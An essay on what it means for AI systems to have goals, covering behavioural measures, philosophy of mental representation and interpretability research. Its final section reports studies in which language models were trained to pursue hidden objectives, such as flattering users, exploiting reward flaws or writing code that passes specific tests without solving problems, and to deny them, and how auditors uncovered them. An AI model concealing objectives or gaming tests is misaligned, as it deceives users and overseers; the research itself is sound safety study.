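In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether models' errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. A model that nearly always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. They measure incoherence as the share of the error due to variance.

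In tests of scientific reasoning, programming and safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As models grew larger, they became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal.

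Their results make it harder to explain models' errors in these tests by a single fixed goal. But a biased model might have the right goal and repeat an error because of a false belief. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either, because an agent can pursue the same goal by different means on different occasions, as a chess player does when she varies her openings while still trying to win.

Some evaluations use grades instead of formulas. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The protocol tests whether a system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. It gives the lowest grade to systems that have no representation of a goal and merely react. This conflates whether a system represents a goal with whether ascribing a goal to it helps predict its behavior.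 AlphaGo's policy network merely reacts to the board, but it is easy to predict if we treat it as a player that wants to win.

### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Several of their objections involve changing the mouse's maze.

First, they remove the cheese. Every route is now equally good for getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. MEG gives every mouse in this maze a score of zero, because no mouse can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

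The reply shows that a MEG score of zero doesn't rule out a goal. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze may well want cheese, but MEG can't detect this from that maze alone. The obvious remedy is to test the mouse in mazes that contain cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory handle cases like the empty maze. But acting randomly and acting optimally give the same result there, so the method's formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

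Next, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed towards the black hole depends on how we model the situation. But if every policy has the same expected utility, the only maximum entropy policy is the random one, and the score is zero. The mouse could score higher for entering the black hole from the left, but that is a different goal, because the mouse can affect which side it enters from.

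Their objection about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can offer it mozzarella, or feed it first, and compare the scores of the rival goals. This method compares two goals at a time, but there is no complete list of goals to compare, so an observer can show that one description predicts better than another but not that it is the best.

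Finally, they add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop. MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

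Part of this difficulty comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard describe the example. They say that the mice decide simultaneously and that each observes the other's decision, but these can't both be true. If neither mouse sees the other's move before deciding, there is a loop only between their strategies, not between their moves. An observer can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat that mouse as part of the other's environment. This is easy with trained models because an engineer can freeze their parameters. But the resulting score applies only against that fixed opponent, and two systems that keep adapting to each other remain a problem for these measures.

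Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model used to study it. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that we can't say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference, which includes the boundary between the system and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective and not of the system.

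The objection is too hasty. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, the mouse's score of 0.19 nats is a fact about the mouse, given the maze, the cheese and the two possible moves. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, and we have no similar rule for converting a goal-directedness score from one choice of variables to another.

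### What a high score justifies

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 nats per move, fifty moves by the mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over chance by about 15,000 to 1. That justifies predicting the mouse's next move in the same mazes by supposing that it wants the cheese.

But strong evidence that a mouse isn't moving at random may not help an observer tell which of two goals it has. Wherever the cheese is the only yellow object, the goal of reaching cheese and the goal of reaching yellow things get the same score. To ascribe a particular goal, the observer still has to compare its score with the scores of rival goals in situations where different moves would best achieve them.

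A high score also doesn't show how the system works, because two programs that make the same moves get the same score even if they choose those moves in different ways.

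## Whether a goal must be represented inside the system

Two programs can make the same moves in every test even though only one of them contains a representation of the outcome both reach. Representationalists think a belief or desire requires an inner representation with matching content, so they ascribe the goal only to that program. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them, so they can ascribe the goal to both.

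### The causal argument

Jerry Fodor is the best-known defender of inner representation. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) quotes his claim that to have a belief or desire is to be in "some computational relation to an internal representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* illustrates this with boxes. A mouse wants cheese if its "desire box" contains a sentence, in the brain's own code, meaning that the mouse gets cheese. It believes that the cheese is on the left if its "belief box" contains a sentence with that meaning. The boxes stand for how the brain uses a sentence. For example, perception puts sentences in the belief box, and these combine with sentences in the desire box to produce actions.

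The main philosophical argument for requiring such a state concerns causes.

1. A system has a goal only if the goal explains some of its behaviour.
2. A goal explains behaviour only if it causes it.
3. A goal can cause behaviour only through an inner state that has the goal as its content.
4. So a system without such a state has no goal.

The first premise is reasonable, since people ascribe goals largely to explain what systems do. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, traces the second premise to a challenge from Davidson. Suppose a man opens a window. He wants fresh air, and he also wants to hear the band outside. Either desire would make sense of what he did, but perhaps he did it only for the air. Davidson explains this by saying that only the desire for air caused him to open the window. He challenged anyone who rejects this explanation to say what else connects a reason with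 an action.

The third premise seems plausible because a goal usually lies in the future and may never come about, so something already inside the system must cause its behavior. When a mouse searches an empty maze for cheese, a representation of cheese is an obvious candidate for that cause, but the cause need not be a representation. In his account of dispositions, Quine stresses that sugar dissolves because of its structure. A mouse might likewise search because of how its brain is wired.

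It is also hard to see how content could cause anything. A key stamped "front door" opens the door because of its teeth, and on Fodor's theory the brain's machinery similarly responds only to the form of its inner sentences. *It Is What You Think* discusses the worry that content therefore makes no difference to behaviour, which Fodor named "epiphobia". The standard answer is that the machinery handles sentences by their form in a way that suits their meaning, as a calculator does with numerals. But then content explains behaviour only because the mechanism is suitably arranged. A mechanism could also be arranged to bring a mouse to cheese without containing a sentence about cheese, so the third premise needs further support.

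### Four demands

The dispute is clearer if we separate four requirements someone might set for ascribing a goal to a system. Each is stricter than the one before.

1. *No inner condition*: the right behaviour is enough, whatever produces it.
2. *Organisation*: some lasting feature of the system's structure must account for its behaviour in many situations.
3. *Information*: some of its inner states must carry information about what it pursues, such as where the cheese is.
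4. *A token*: the system must contain an explicit representation of the goal itself.

Dennett's definition of an intentional system places no condition on what is inside the system, though he expects anything that behaves versatilely to be complex inside. Quine's treatment of dispositions requires some internal organisation. Fodor requires an internal token that represents the goal, at least for any desire that explains what a creature does. He summed up his position as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", a phrase Chandler quotes.

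On a definition of Dennett's that Chandler also quotes, a system represents something explicitly only if it contains a physical structure, such as a string of symbols, that belongs to an interpreted system of such structures. The structure must be in the right place to do its job, and some mechanism must be able to read it. Chandler notes that people generally don't want to count a neural network's connection strengths as explicit representations, so a goal that existed only in a trained model's parameters would not count as explicit.

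Dretske's view is closest to the demand for information, but he asks for more than a state that happens to carry it. He wanted to show how content "gets its hands on the steering wheel" (quoted in Egan, *How to Think about Mental Content*), so he distinguished what triggers an event from what set things up so that the trigger would work. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but the electrician's wiring explains why pressing the button rings a bell.

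Dretske applied this to a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes. One inner state registers the light, another is the rat's desire for food, and together they trigger the movement. If training connected the first state to the movement *because* that state indicated the light, then what the state indicates, its content, helps explain why the rat presses the lever. This explanation depends on the rat's history. A chance duplicate without that history would press the lever too, so Dretske's account faces the same difficulty as accounts based on selected functions.

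Hubinger and colleagues require more than Fodor does, because they count a system as an optimiser only if it runs a search as well as explicitly representing its objective. They call a learned model that meets this definition a mesa-optimiser.

### A machine that looks everything up

The strongest case for requiring some inner condition comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The paper attacks a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, but its counterexample also applies to goals.

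Suppose a team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so fast. When someone types a sentence A, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

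This machine can converse sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The resulting games may be brilliant, but we can't judge the copier's intelligence from them.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. On Block's rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation needs about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to cover every possible case, so a counterexample can refute it even if nobody could build it. The reply also applies to Dennett, because he says that having beliefs and desires is nothing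 more than being predictable in a certain way. It would not apply to someone who said only that, among systems anyone could build, good enough behaviour is a reliable sign of the right internal organisation.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. For example, unlike a person, the machine has nothing to say once its list runs out. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block accepts that a person with unlimited memory and motivation might be able to continue the conversation for ever, while the machine could not. But he points out that describing this difference requires distinguishing a person's capacity for thought from their memory and motivation, and these are facts about how the person works inside.

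Block allows that intelligent systems may differ from us internally. He imagines Martians who publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour, so it supports some condition on a system's inner workings, but not Fodor's in particular.

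### The mouse's table

We can build a small version of Block's machine. A mouse and a piece of cheese sit on different squares of a 10 by 10 grid. The mouse can be on any of the 100 squares and the cheese on any of the remaining 99, which makes 9,900 arrangements.

One program, the planner, works out how many steps the cheese is from each square next to the mouse. It moves the mouse to the square with the fewest steps, and if two squares tie, it moves sideways. Someone runs the planner once for each arrangement of mouse and cheese and writes the 9,900 moves in a table. A second program looks up its move in this table. The two programs make the same move in every arrangement, so any test of behaviour on this grid will give the same result for both.

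An 11 by 11 grid has 121 × 120 = 14,520 arrangements. The planner can handle all of them, but the table has no entry for 4,620 of them, even if its old entries still apply to the old squares. If one of the 98 empty squares on the original grid may be blocked, the table needs 98 × 9,900 = 970,200 more entries, but the planner can count steps around the obstacle.

The programs differ in how they work as well as in what they would do in new cases, so testing them may not be enough to tell them apart. New cases are the easiest way to find the difference, but we can extend the table to cover any finite set of cases, as Block did, and no test within that set would then separate the two programs. Even if the mouse never leaves its 10 by 10 grid, the planner could cope with a larger one because of how it works.

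An engineer can also show the difference between the planner and the table without a new grid. If she changes "fewest" to "most" in the planner's instructions, the mouse runs away from the cheese wherever the cheese is. To do the same with the table, she would have to rewrite its entries one by one. A single feature explains the planner's moves in all 9,900 arrangements, whereas each move in the table has a separate cause, and those moves fit together only because the planner produced them.

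So the difference between the programs is internal, but both have a state that carries information about where the cheese is, because the second program needs this to find the right entry. Requiring a system to carry such information therefore doesn't distinguish them. The planner also contains no token of its goal. It stores the position of the cheese, but nothing in its memory means that the mouse is to get there. The planner follows the instruction "Move to the square with the fewest steps left", but it doesn't store or consult that instruction as data.

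A third program could have such a token. Suppose it reads the name of its target from a slot in its memory, which currently contains "cheese", and plans a route to whatever the slot names. An engineer could make it head for water by changing that one word. The token makes the goal easy to replace, but the planner uses the same calculation to find the cheese and is just as good at reaching it. If this program has the goal of reaching the cheese, it is hard to see why the planner doesn't.

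### When training would produce a planner

Hubinger and colleagues state that a model that learns a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser. The planner is harder to classify. It searches through moves and scores them, but its scoring standard is part of its instructions, so whether it "explicitly represents" its objective depends on how strictly we take those words. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general, precise definition of an optimiser.

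They also explain why training might favour a model that searches. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options still in play. Let P be the number of bits available in training, N the number of situations that each need a different policy, and x the number of bits that the model's own search contributes in each situation. Producing a model that can do this much searching uses up f(x) of the training bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so the total for each one is

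(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that producing a model that can contribute 10 bits in each situation through search uses 200 of them. In a single situation, training without search gives 1,000 bits, while training with search gives 800 + 10 = 810. In 100 situations, training without search gives 10 bits for each, while training with search gives 8 + 10 = 18. In this example, search gives more bits per situation once there are more than 20 situations.

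Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. They add that how engineers penalise complexity could also matter. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a preference for short programs favours search. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because following a ready-made rule is quicker than searching.

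The model gives some reason to expect planners in varied environments, but it doesn't show that only planners have goals. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to make a system pursue something coherent, but they admit that it is unclear whether search is sufficient or necessary for this. Their definition identifies a kind of system that worries them, and it doesn't need to be an account of goals in general to do so.

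### The queen that came out early

Dennett gave the most famous counterexample to the view that a goal requires an inner token, in his review of the book in which Fodor proposed a language of thought. The designer of a chess program told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program had many levels of explicit representation, but no part of it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

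Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions are useful but thinks we need to ask how they relate to what the program does represent. He first distinguishes the program's text from what the machine constructs while running. The text might never mention deploying the queen, but it might contain an instruction to set a goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. The machine would then construct the goal of deploying its queen, and Dennett's example would not count against Fodor's view. Cummins assumes that Dennett had something more interesting in mind, and describes three other ways the queen could come out early.

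In one chess program, the tendency to move the queen early results from the order in which the program considers its pieces. It starts with the lowest-rated and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with another piece. Its designer wrote the test for an acceptable move with later stages of the game in mind, so the test favours aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to pass, so the program soon turns to the queen.

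In another case, the tendency depends on the opponent. The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit by attacking its knights, and only the queen can protect them. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal. He compares the case to directions to his house that rely on counting turns and spotting a neighbour's parked car. Nobody could work out where he lives from the directions alone, but anyone who follows them on the right streets will get there.

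Finally, the program might contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins holds that even this program doesn't believe it should deploy its queen early, because it follows the instruction without representing it. A rubber band follows the rule "If pulled, stretch" in the same sense.

Each explanation implies a different way to stop the behaviour.

| Why the queen comes out early | What would keep it back |
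|---|---|
| The program sets itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece | Rating another piece higher |
| Other pieces' opening moves aren't aggressive enough | Valuing aggression less in the opening |
| Opponents attack the knights | An opponent who leaves the knights alone |
| An instruction requires it | Changing the instruction |

The designer's remark predicts the program's usual play equally well in all four cases. But to predict how the program will play against an unusual opponent, or after someone adjusts the scores, an observer needs to know which explanation is right. This is a good reason to care about a system's organisation even when a psychological description already predicts its usual behaviour.

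Cummins reserves the word "belief" for a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence. Most people believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and they infer that they should check the plug. A repair expert may simply follow the rule "If it doesn't start, check the plug". The rule is faster, but the belief has more uses. It could also lead someone to unplug a food mixer before cleaning the blades.

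A goal isn't a claim to assess against evidence, so it needs a different test. We can check whether the system finds other ways to get the same result when its first way fails. Dennett's chess program may well fail this test. If a program merely looked for aggressive moves, nothing would lead it to clear a path when its own pawns shut the queen in. It would tend to bring the queen out without having the goal of doing so.

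Chandler disagrees and suggests that the program tacitly wants its queen out. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if some trait has the function of bringing that outcome about and no inner state has the function of eliciting that behaviour. He would also ascribe a tacit desire to a fungus that strangles and eats roundworms. But in some of Cummins's cases, early queen moves are an unintended side effect. Nothing in the program then has the function of producing them, so Chandler's definition gives no reason to ascribe the desire.

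Dennett's example shows that a psychological description can be useful without matching any token in the system, but it is a doubtful example of a goal. The planner is a better example, because it gets the mouse to the cheese from any square and around obstacles without containing a token that represents that goal.

### Rules for using representations

Another argument against requiring tokens everywhere is that it leads to a regress. Suppose engineers store the sentence "Get the cheese" in the planner's memory. The sentence has no effect until some mechanism acts on it. They could also store the rule "Choose moves that achieve the stored goal", but the program would need a way to apply this rule. If it had to consult another stored rule each time, it would never move. At some point, the program has to act in a certain way because of how it is built.

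According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's theory allows a system to follow rules it doesn't represent, and in any computer some rules must be built in. The theory does require the system to explicitly represent the data it applies the rules to. Fodor also thought people learn their first language by forming hypotheses in an inner one. When critics asked how anyone learns the inner language, he similarly answered that it is innate, and that the brain doesn't understand it in the way a person understands English.

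Fodor's distinction stops the regress, but it doesn't show that goals must be among the data. The planner's goal is in its rules, while the program with a slot for its target has the same goal in its data. Cummins recalls that AI researchers once argued about whether to store knowledge as statements or build it into procedures, and eventually agreed that the choice depends on what is convenient for the task. Engineers seem to have the same choice about goals, and training might produce either arrangement.

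### Fodor's core cases

Fodor's other reply is that examples like the chess program are not the central ones. He points out that people once called all sorts of liquids water, and chemists then discovered that the liquid that quenches thirst is H₂O. Muddy water counts as water only because it contains enough H₂O. Similarly, he thinks that psychological explanations work because of inner representations, and that cases without them count only in a loose sense.

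Fodor could explain many apparent exceptions in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has always believed that lions don't eat with knives and forks, though the thought had never occurred to them. Fodor can say that this person was only disposed to form the belief, and that the belief explained none of their behavior until they formed it.

To explain why Dretske's rat presses the lever, we need to say that it wants food, has seen the light and believes that pressing the lever when the light flashes brings food. Chandler points out that Dretske found inner states for the desire and the perception, but not for the belief. The belief seems to consist in the way training connected those two states to the movement. Dretske therefore called it tacit, and allowed tacit beliefs only where they connect states that already have content. But if the connection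 explains the rat's behaviour as much as the two states do, a belief can explain behaviour without being explicitly represented.

Fodor has a better case when he argues from particular abilities. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this ability with learning from a phrase book, where a tourist can know how to ask for coffee and nothing else. Fodor explains this ability by proposing that thoughts have parts that the thinker can rearrange. A system that could adopt any goal of the form "put this on that" would give us a similar reason to look for an inner code with separate parts for the objects and the relation. The argument gives no reason to expect such a code in a mouse that only looks for cheese.

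### What a token would mean

Even when scientists find a representation of a goal, they still have to say what makes it one. Egan describes a model of how people reach for an object, due to Shadmehr and Wise. The brain first works out where the hand is from the eyes, muscles and joints, and where the target is from the eyes and the position of the head. It then subtracts one from the other,

X_dv = X_t − X_ee,

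where X_t is the position of the target, X_ee is the position of the hand and X_dv is the movement still needed. Finally, it converts this difference into changes in the angles of the joints. It keeps updating these quantities as the hand moves, until the difference is zero.

This is a very clear example of an inner representation of a goal. Yet Egan notes that a sailor who knew the positions of his ship and of some buried treasure, relative to his home port, could find his course by the same subtraction. The mathematics doesn't determine whether X_t stands for a cup or for treasure. X_t stands for the cup because of how the calculation connects to the eyes and the arm.

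Dennett and Fodor disagree about how far a state's function determines its meaning. Dennett thinks the meaning depends on the state's function in the whole system. According to Dennett, Fodor accepts that a state's role makes it a belief rather than a desire, but thinks the role has little to do with what the belief is about. Fodor thinks that depends on a causal link between the inner symbol and the property it stands for. So he has to allow that a frog could believe one thing even if everything about its way of life favoured a different account of what it believes. Dennett denies that this is possible.

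For goals, Dennett's view is more convincing. Suppose the slot in the third program contains the word "cheese", but a bug makes the program plan a route to the water whenever it reads that word. An engineer who looked only at the slot would predict the wrong destination. We can infer the program's goal from the token only if we also know how the rest of the program uses it, so anyone who thinks a goal requires a token still has to rely on the system's organisation.

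### How much organisation is enough

The arguments support requiring organisation. On this view, a system has a goal if a few lasting features of its structure lead it to the same outcome from many starting points, and changing those features would change its behaviour in all those cases together. This requires more than the right behaviour, which a long enough list could produce, but it doesn't require a token that stands for the goal, since the planner has a goal without one.

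The stronger demands still apply to some goals. To follow a piece of cheese to any square on the grid, a system needs information about the cheese's position, in the form of an inner state that varies with it. An agent that only moves right can reach the end of a level without information about where the end is. A system that can take on a new goal on request, or keep one in mind while it does something else, needs a state that it can set, store and use later. In those cases Fodor is probably right to expect something like a token.

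Organisation is a matter of degree, because some tables are more organised than the one with 9,900 entries but less organised than the planner. The best move depends only on how far away the cheese is in each direction, so a table of distances needs 19 × 19 − 1 = 360 entries. An 11 by 11 grid has 440 such combinations, so the table lacks entries for 80 of them. But on an open grid, the program only needs as input whether the cheese is to the mouse's left, to its right or in the same column, and whether it is above, below or in the same row. That makes 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 entries, and a program with this table matches the planner on an open grid of any size.

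The eight-entry program doesn't search and doesn't represent its goal, but it gets the mouse to the cheese even on grids that nobody had in mind when writing it. So there is much better reason to ascribe the goal to it than to the program with 9,900 entries. But it fails when someone blocks the square between the mouse and a piece of cheese in the same row. The planner takes the mouse around the obstacle, while the eight-entry program keeps pushing the mouse against it.

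## What looking inside a network can and cannot show

Anyone who reads the planner's instructions can see why it brings the mouse to the cheese, but people cannot read a trained network this way because its organisation lies in millions or billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal states do. It might confirm or correct the goals people ascribe from behaviour, or even make behavioural evidence unnecessary.

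### Reading activations and changing them

A network's parameters stay the same once training ends, but for each input the network computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, in stages called layers. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from these activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a probe that tests whether a language model registers that a sentence is true.

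1. Give the model many true and false sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican".
2. Record the activations that each sentence produces in one layer.
3. Label each record "true" or "false".
4. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.
5. Test the probe on new sentences.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about truth. But the model might never use that information, just as a tree doesn't use the information its rings carry about its age.

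In an intervention, researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing some of them while it is running and seeing whether its output changes. They may set a number by hand, add a fixed pattern, or copy in activations from a run on a different input. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from the activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations for a black tile on one square into those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

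Most philosophical theories explain what a mental state is about in terms of the information it carries or how the system uses it. Chalmers points out that probes provide evidence of information and interventions provide evidence of use.

### The cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

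The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in many of the others it went towards the corner. The researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy using three distances. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they allowed for the number of steps. Neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" describes this agent well on its own.

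The network has 128 grids of activations, called channels, about halfway through. In 11 of them, the highest activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

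They then set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

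The channels that Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal could equally be part of a belief about where the cheese is. A high activation might mean "go here" or "the cheese is here". The agent sometimes ignored a place that the researchers had marked, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This is odd if the mark means "go here", though a stronger pull towards the corner might have outweighed it. A better test would be to train the network further so that it avoids cheese. If it used the same channels to keep away, they would represent where the cheese is, not where to go.

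If the channels represent a belief, editing them is like deceiving a mouse about where the cheese is without changing its desire for cheese. The network's desire would lie in how later layers respond to the channels, much as the planner's goal lies in its instructions.

### Looking for preferences

Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Researchers training a probe for the positions of Othello tiles can get the right labels from the board. But to label activations by goal, they would already need to know which goals the system has.

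Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took their labels from the models' choices. They offered two language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which task each model chose to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for every task. They then trained a probe of the form

predicted utility = w · x + b,

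where x is the list of activations after the model reads a task, b is a constant, and w is a list of weights that the researchers call the preference vector.

The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then added a multiple of w to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the multiple, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Adding a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

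The probe might have been detecting harmful content, which these models normally avoid, rather than preference. Gemma's usual choices fit both explanations equally well. To distinguish them, the researchers compared harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks. The probe usually scored the harmless versions higher, by an average of 4.52, but when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, it scored the harmful versions higher, by 1.15. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text still scored the harmless versions higher. This is good evidence that the preference vector follows what the model favours in its current role.

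The probe was even more accurate on Qwen, but adding the probe's preference vector had no comparable effect on Qwen's choices. Perhaps Qwen doesn't use that information when it chooses, or perhaps changing one layer is the wrong way to intervene on its architecture. In either case, the probe's high accuracy was a poor guide to what would change Qwen's behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a similar gap. Its researchers used probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. A flexible probe correctly identified the contents of up to 75.7% of the squares, compared with 39.1% for a simple linear probe on grids of the same size. The flexible probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers used other probes to predict the model's coming moves. The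 best predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

These results suggest that the model had a rough map and a rough plan. But when the researchers copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once. The information that the probes found in one layer may also be in other layers, so changing one copy makes little difference.

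Interventions can also reveal influences on behaviour that a transcript doesn't show. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, invented two meaningless "zones" and added a positive or negative activation pattern while a model was writing about one of them. They then removed the pattern and asked the model to choose a zone. The pattern affected the choice even when every visible word was the same and only the model's stored activations differed. This effect was nearly absent before the model was trained on people's preferences between answers. No one could have explained the choice from the text alone, but Berg and Kaiser still needed the choice to show that the hidden state mattered.

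### Classifying whole networks

Some researchers have looked for a general sign of having a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) start from the idea that policies are more goal-directed if they do well on sparse rewards, which pay out in only a few situations and so tend to require planning ahead. They score a policy π by

G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | dense reward).

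If both kinds of reward are equally likely in advance and a classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a sparse reward, the score is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

To create a substitute for sparse reward in a language model, the researchers trained copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, grading some copies on every token, or piece of text, and others on one random token per answer. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations. It then correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems, placing those graded on ten tokens between those graded on one and those graded on all.

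The classifier had clearly learned something general about how the grading affected the models. But a model graded on one random token doesn't need to plan further ahead than a model graded on all of them, so the difference it detected was probably not goal-directedness. The classifier also doesn't show what goal a model might have.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's task from its parameters. In a test of up to 1,000 small point-sorting networks, neither a simple classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that so many different sets of parameters can serve one goal that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable.

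This conclusion is too strong. A network's parameters determine how it sorts every point, so networks that sort points differently must have different parameters, even if the classifiers couldn't detect the difference.

Raw parameters are also hard to compare. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a network's hidden layers changes the list of parameters but not the function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a classifier that reads the raw list has to learn to ignore the differences between them. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) notes that earlier researchers still managed to predict from parameters which dataset a network had trained on. Many newer methods avoid the ordering problem by giving each network chosen inputs and studying the outputs, so they rely partly on the network's behaviour.

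### Auditing for hidden objectives

Researchers can test their methods by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking someone else to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training assigns rewards, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

This kind of exercise needs new investigators each time, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues automated it in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if one was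 right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The most useful tool had another model write many texts for the suspect model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% and required no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing.

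One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight when it had a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Some of the active features concerned AI governance, so the investigator asked about policy until the bias showed in the model's answers. In another case, the features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests without solving the problem.

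Looking inside therefore helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. But they chose behaviours they could confirm by watching the models, so the benchmark measures how well inner evidence helps someone discover facts about behaviour, and it can't show that inner evidence could replace those facts.

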